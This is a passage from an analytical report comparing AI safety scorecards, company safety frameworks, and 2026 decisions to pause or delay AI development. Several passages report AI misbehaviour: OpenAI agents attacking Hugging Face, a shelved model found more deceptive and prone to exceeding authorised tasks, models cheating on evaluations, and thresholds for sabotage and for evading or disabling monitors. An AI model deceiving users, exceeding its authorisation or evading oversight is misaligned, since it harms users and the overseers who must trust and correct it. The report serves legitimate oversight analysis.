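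FLI could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming the reviewers. Readers could then see whether the gap between two companies' grades is larger than the reviewers' disagreement about either company. Without that information, the broad tiers are much more credible than the order of companies with similar scores.

### Documents and conduct

FLI tries to grade what companies do. For risk assessment, it asks reviewers to consider the tests companies have run and to ignore promises. For governance, it looks for evidence of how companies treat employees who raise concerns. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

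Most of the evidence still comes from the companies. FLI acknowledges that it has to assume their official reports are truthful and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Some important practices are not graded at all. FLI leaves out spending on protecting model weights, for instance, because companies rarely reveal it.

Disclosing more can count against a company. OpenAI reported that outside testers finished only after broad internal use of the model had begun, and FLI then recommended that OpenAI assess internal risks earlier. FLI did not give this advice to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose timing it had no information on. It also described OpenAI as the only company to disclose this timing, overlooking Meta's answer that its outside tests came before broad internal use.

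New laws may provide better evidence. From 2028, an Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor can have no financial interest in the company and will see unredacted documents. The company must publish a redacted report. In the meantime, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly treats the index as a guide to companies' governance, not as certification that any model is safe.

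### What happens when a company ignores the survey

The five companies that answered the Summer survey took the top five places, with Z.ai fifth. Companies with better practices have more reason to answer, so this doesn't show that answering raises a grade.

Ignoring the survey directly lowers a company's score only slightly, since taking part is one of the ten indicators in information sharing. If reviewers gave all ten equal weight, taking part would account for a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. The loss of evidence probably matters more, because almost half of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, which few companies publish.

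xAI answered in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026. Its grade fell from D to F in governance and from C to D in information sharing, the domains where survey answers are likely to help most. But the survey cannot account for every fall. DeepSeek's overall score dropped by slightly more than xAI's, and DeepSeek had not answered either time.

### FLI as judge and campaigner

FLI wants governments to regulate AI companies, and low grades help its case. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. When it released the Winter grades, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that US AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). With the Summer edition, he warned that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities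 grow*, 2026).

The index also reflects FLI's politics. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another covers companies' positions on AI safety laws, so a company could manage its models carefully and still lose credit for opposing a bill.

The statement seems to have little effect on grades. Like the survey, it is one of ten indicators in its domain. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but the company still got a D for information sharing.

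FLI's main safeguard is leaving the grading to the panel, whose members it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. That protects against financial pressure from companies but does not make the panel neutral. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Krueger, in a statement FLI published with the results, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

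The published evidence protects better against bias. Anyone can compare the grading sheets and survey answers with the reviewers' comments, and FLI invites corrections. Readers can therefore find factual errors fairly easily, but they can't check how a reviewer turned the facts into a letter grade. FLI also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law, so that they don't assume companies in China have no obligations just because they haven't made voluntary promises.

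### Other scorecards and trackers

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, grades only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. SaferAI's researchers score each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

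Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard, so the scores don't measure the share of risk that companies control. A company that copied the best provision from any competitor on each criterion would score 51%. The researchers found plans for dealing with loss of control especially weak, since most companies described research they hoped to do instead of specific safeguards.

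SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores, so outsiders can check its judgements more closely than FLI's. It also discloses a conflict of interest, having helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. A more basic limitation is that a company can score well for a promise it does not keep. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a report on the model. In California, a large developer can now be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

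The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman did most of the work on AI Lab Watch and rebuilt it in 2025. It covered a wider range of practices than SaferAI does, including safety research. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" but thought they were much better than nothing, and that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. In *I made a new safety scorecard*, he announced a companion site that analysed companies' tests for dangerous abilities, and described it as roughly the only such analysis. His profile on a discussion forum now lists AI Lab Watch as past work.

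Other trackers follow the promises companies made at the Seoul summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises these promises. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, rated how well each signatory had kept its promise to publish a framework. The Midas Project credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as model autonomy and deception, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. METR compares the published frameworks without grading them.

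The simplest Seoul measure is whether a framework exists, since checking this requires almost no judgement. Stelling and colleagues listed six signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

| Tracker | What it covers | Who grades | Last known update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Practices, policies and harms | Seven outside reviewers | July 2026 |
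| SaferAI's ratings | Safety frameworks | SaferAI's researchers | July 2026 |
| METR's comparison | Safety frameworks | No grades | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Practices against extreme risks | Stein-Perlman | September 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Frameworks promised at Seoul | The Midas Project | Unclear |

FLI and SaferAI still maintain their scorecards. AI Lab Watch shows how fragile such a project can be when it depends on one person. FLI still uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research but has to add newer publications itself.

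### Do the rankings agree?

FLI and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they order Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. In FLI's Winter edition, from the same month, Google DeepMind was far ahead of the other two, and xAI was slightly ahead of Meta. Eight of the ten possible pairs among these five companies are in the same order on both scorecards.

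Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement over Meta to what each scorecard measures. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. Google DeepMind does better when graders also count safety research and reports on individual models. AI Lab Watch counted both and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

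The scorecards' agreement on the top companies is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. FLI uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although FLI's own panel decides the grades, so an omission by SaferAI could affect both scorecards. Both also depend heavily on what companies publish, which favours those that write the most about safety.

### Whether grades change what companies do

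Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings can work through reputation, particularly when a company's reputation affects its recruitment or its relations with regulators. Articles such as Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) bring the low grades to a wide audience. However, both SaferAI and FLI describe influence on companies as something their scorecards may achieve or aim for, not as an established result.

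Companies have responded most clearly to FLI's scorecard by completing its survey. In Winter 2025, FLI credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with becoming more transparent by completing it, and advised Meta to do the same. Meta completed the next survey, but xAI stopped responding, so the number of participating companies stayed at five. Completing a survey gives outsiders information but doesn't necessarily make any model safer.

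Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a more substantial example. In Winter 2025, FLI reported that the company had promised to publish it soon, and by the Summer edition it had done so. Anthropic's governance grade rose from B− to B. FLI's questions may have encouraged the company to publish, but it made the promise before it saw the Winter grades and may have planned to publish anyway.

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is even harder to attribute to the index. Meta published a more detailed framework, ran more internal and external tests, and improved its grade in four of the six domains. These changes match much of FLI's earlier advice, but they also followed a change in Meta's leadership. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the EU, and several other companies were updating their frameworks too. Meta also improved less than its change in rank suggests. Only 0.07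 points separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025, and the scores of the companies in fourth and fifth place then fell. Meta would have come fourth in Summer 2026 even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

Other advice has had little visible effect. In both editions, FLI urged Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable, but reviewers still found few quantitative thresholds in Summer 2026. FLI found no independent review of internal safety tests at any of the nine companies. In Winter 2025, FLI criticised Anthropic for omitting a human uplift trial, which compares how well people can do dangerous work with and without a model's help. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, the model FLI graded next.

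## What companies have done when indicators moved

A shared indicator would influence a company most directly if the company's safety framework set a value at which it had to act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all treat the automation of AI research as a danger in their frameworks, but none ties its threshold to METR's time horizon, Epoch's index or any other public number. The companies did hold back some training and at least one model in 2026, citing private tests, a security incident and a wish for better safeguards.

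### Thresholds for automated AI research

Four documents set out the thresholds: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, covering Google DeepMind) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Company | Threshold | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of AI | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Work on security and monitoring goals, and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports |
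| OpenAI (High) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
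| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | An unnamed "governance function" | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google DeepMind (automation) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | An unnamed "governance function" | The same, with a higher recommended level of security |
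| Meta (Critical) | Continued development could contribute substantially to new abilities appearing faster than Meta can evaluate them | Chief AI officer and director of alignment and risk | Safeguards that bring the risk down before development continues |

Anthropic defines faster progress most precisely. In its example, computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The new rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This condition guards against one weakness in METR's estimate of 1.9, which is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

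AI doesn't have to cause the whole doubling, as long as it plausibly accounts for a substantial part and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

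METR looked for this kind of acceleration with Anthropic's private version of Epoch's index, so a shared method already has some influence on the answer. But the policy refers only to "aggregate capabilities", so Anthropic could switch to another measure without changing the policy.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Its internal safety group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which company leaders accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold would take effect too late. For example, OpenAI could advance at five times the 2024 pace for seven months, making almost three years' worth of progress, before it had to stop. OpenAI also hasn't defined a generation of progress or "several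 months". According to the paper, self-improvement was the only tracked risk in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 that no outside evaluator had examined.

The critique proposes that OpenAI stop development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This would make a shared indicator binding, but METR's measure isn't yet reliable for tasks that long (about 334 working hours). Whether a company could continue development might depend on how METR scored the runs in which the company's model cheated.

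Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below each of its main thresholds to give itself time to prepare. It may base its judgement on tests, expert opinion and its own record of speeding up AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, found the new section on governance thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google requires a safety case for release and high-risk internal use but "not further development". It counts automating AI research as high-risk use. Google could therefore continue training a model that had crossed the threshold, but it would need internal approval before using the model to develop its successor. This requirement targets the feedback loop fairly well, provided that the approvers are willing to refuse.

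Meta's framework now covers loss of control and AI research automation, which its earlier version did not. Meta has no fixed set of tests, and it lets its two responsible executives decide what level of risk is "acceptable". It promises to update its internal risk assessments faster after any "unprecedentedly rapid" rise in relevant capabilities, but gives no rate.

The frameworks are vaguer about autonomy outside research. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage inside a company, and Google DeepMind has one for models that can evade basic oversight. Meta's scenarios include AI systems that disable or deceive their monitors. OpenAI places long-range autonomy and self-replication in a research category, which has no thresholds. A perfect score on a test like RepliBench would therefore not automatically oblige OpenAI to act, although the company might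 respond by moving self-replication to a tracked category.

### How the pledges to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had concluded that that level of capability didn't justify the stronger safeguards. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. Staff would instead have to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This made the policy more adaptable but harder to connect to any fixed indicator.

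Anthropic kept its central promise in that revision, describing it as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still barred the company from deploying or even storing a model that had passed a threshold unless the required safeguards were in place.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the strongest safeguards, and writes of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a model that crosses the AI research threshold in two situations:

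- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

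In other cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists some duties that apply whatever competitors do: maintaining existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, and pursuing the company's published safety goals once it crosses the AI research threshold. But Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than "hard commitments".

Anthropic's reason is that one company's pause may not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

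In an earlier version of its framework, Meta promised that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The same row of the new framework is headed "Develop with Mitigations", and stopping is no longer the stated response. The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because Meta still makes further development conditional on an acceptable level of risk. Meta described the new framework as more rigorous, and it does cover more risks.

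OpenAI has kept the strongest language on halting. Its 2023 framework (OpenAI, 2023) limited deployment or development according to a model's level of risk, and its 2025 framework still prescribes a halt for Critical models. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than that competitor.

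The outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* said that Anthropic had pledged to slow down only if every competitor did the same, and that this pledge "never has to be kept" because at least one competitor would always refuse.

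Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but it makes the pledge depend on information that the company mostly lacks. To know whether it is far ahead, Anthropic would need to know what its competitors' internal models can do, and public indicators don't cover those models. The indicators that are available give little reason to expect a delay. In September 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were too close to separate on Epoch's index, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that it was far ahead. The second condition needs comparable evidence about safeguards, which shared measures of monitoring and security could provide if companies published them.

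### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level was first tested in August 2026, over cybersecurity rather than AI research. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, the company determined from its own tests and expert assessments that Astra, a model it was developing, might have Critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for slowing down. Right after the attack, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August while the company used smaller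 runs to check how the models behaved.

OpenAI also began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. These changes were costly, and OpenAI made them without knowing whether its competitors were taking similar precautions. The company later pointed this out, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

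It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework prescribes. Some training of Astra continued under the strictest security rules. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August, when Astra had possibly already reached it, OpenAI was still promising the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. The framework allows this because a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides when they are adequate.

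OpenAI's account of the pause doesn't mention a shared indicator. A shared indicator would also have supported a pause, since AISI had reported in May that the newest models' hacking abilities were far above its trend.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

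A private test prompted this decision. No capability index could have replaced that test, because the problem was how the model behaved, and a model can score higher on Epoch's index or METR's tasks while becoming less honest. The framework's thresholds don't cover this case either, because they depend on what a model can do. OpenAI had announced in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. On the day of the Reuters report, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

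OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that the new requirements slow its releases. The requirements now include a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The delay was commercially short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. GPT-6.1 Astra is still the clearest case in 2026 of a company giving up a planned release because of a test result, but outsiders can't judge how strict the standard was because they were never able to test the model.

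### The calls to slow down

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter didn't commit any company to slowing down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on 12 September, urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat reported that he attributed recent progress mainly to AI's growing ability to help build its successors. METR was then a month into its assessment of Anthropic and had published nothing about it, so its estimate can't have prompted the essay, but Amodei had access to the internal data that METR was studying. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026)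 reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the call.

Amodei turned the call into proposals for legislation on 30 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders must test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators must work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's
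- a speed limit must prevent AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors
- the government must be able to slow the frontier, which would include blocking risky training

The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. According to Tech Trenches, when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

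How much a wait slows progress depends on how long the company holds off using each new model. Suppose a company finishes a better model every six weeks, and building each one depends entirely on using the one before. A two-week wait would stretch the cycle to eight weeks, slowing progress to three-quarters of its original pace. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch it to between 15 and 19 weeks, slowing progress to between about a third and two-fifths of the original pace. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

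A waiting period has the advantage of not requiring anyone to measure how much of the research AI is doing. Someone still has to decide which models are strong enough to be covered, and a general index such as Epoch's could help with that. Amodei's 14-day rule leaves that decision to Anthropic, which also decides where safety research ends and capabilities work begins.

Although Amodei opposes a general pause, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Mowshowitz criticized Amodei from the other side, for asserting without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

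A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reported that the limits would be based on pretraining loss and other tests, as in Pachocki's proposal, and that society would decide how far they could rise.

This is the most direct proposal for using a shared indicator to control development. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand, so a limit would still be needed if the system behaved well in tests. But they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

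### Anthropic after METR's report

In his reply to METR's report, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks. The analysis would cover where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy and what new safety and security steps it was taking. McCandlish is one of the two people who formally judge the company's risk reports, so he helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold and what it does next.

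Anthropic's most visible action was to postpone training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November essay, in which he wrote that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Anthropic wanted the extra time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. He called the delay substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he denied that any incident had prompted it. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

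METR's published estimate didn't cause the delay. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, ten days before METR's report, in the filing for its stock-market listing. METR's questions and early findings could still have influenced Anthropic's managers before that disclosure. Anthropic's policy also calls for better security and closer oversight when AI dramatically accelerates research. The delay and the acceleration may well be connected, but Anthropic hasn't given the acceleration as its reason.

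Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a filing to investors carries legal risk. That risk makes the filing better evidence than the essay, but the filing doesn't show how much the delay slowed the company.

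Outsiders will be able to check one consequence of crossing the threshold. If Anthropic's next risk report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, an outside reviewer must see a nearly unredacted copy. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish its disagreements. Anthropic must issue a risk report every three to six months, so the one after August's is due by February 2027.

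### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable organisation. Altman supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. McCandlish stressed that METR's 11-week study was separate from this plan and had begun well before it, because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. But he considered the study a good example of what such evaluators could do.

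Permanent embedded evaluators could fix two weaknesses of the decisions made in 2026 by confirming that a pause took place and by examining models that are never released to the public, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. They might also notice an acceleration sooner than researchers whose study takes months to arrange. Their usefulness would depend largely on who they are and what they may publish. Anthropic's rules for reviewing risk reports exclude organisations whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. It would be sensible to apply the same rule to embedded evaluators, particularly if consulting firms such as Accenture do the work.

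### Indirect influence and the risk of a race

Indicators can also work slowly, by changing what employees, investors and lawmakers believe, so looking only for decisions that follow a published number may understate their effect. The July letter came from employees, who see internal measurements as well as public ones. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, so investors factor some of the cost of caution into the company's value. Amodei's proposals gave lawmakers a list of possible duties, including the outside testing that most shared indicators need.

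Some testimony supports this view. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, though he has an obvious interest in believing so. It is also hard to separate an indicator's effect from that of other events in 2026, because employees had many other reasons for concern, including the Hugging Face attack and their own daily work with agents.

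Investors may not push companies towards caution. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that news of its training delay spread. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

Indicators could also speed up development. A high autonomy score can attract customers and investors even though it is a warning to regulators, and traders already study METR's chart. A company that falls behind on such a ranking has a reason to train its next model sooner. OpenAI made its "automated research intern" a public goal, although the same ability brings AI systems closer to building their successors. The decisions described here include no known case of a company speeding up to improve its score, but a company would be unlikely to give that as its reason.

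The danger is smaller for measures of oversight, such as the share of agent activity a company monitors or the share of planted misconduct its monitors catch. Competing to raise those numbers would make companies safer, as long as outsiders could check the results.
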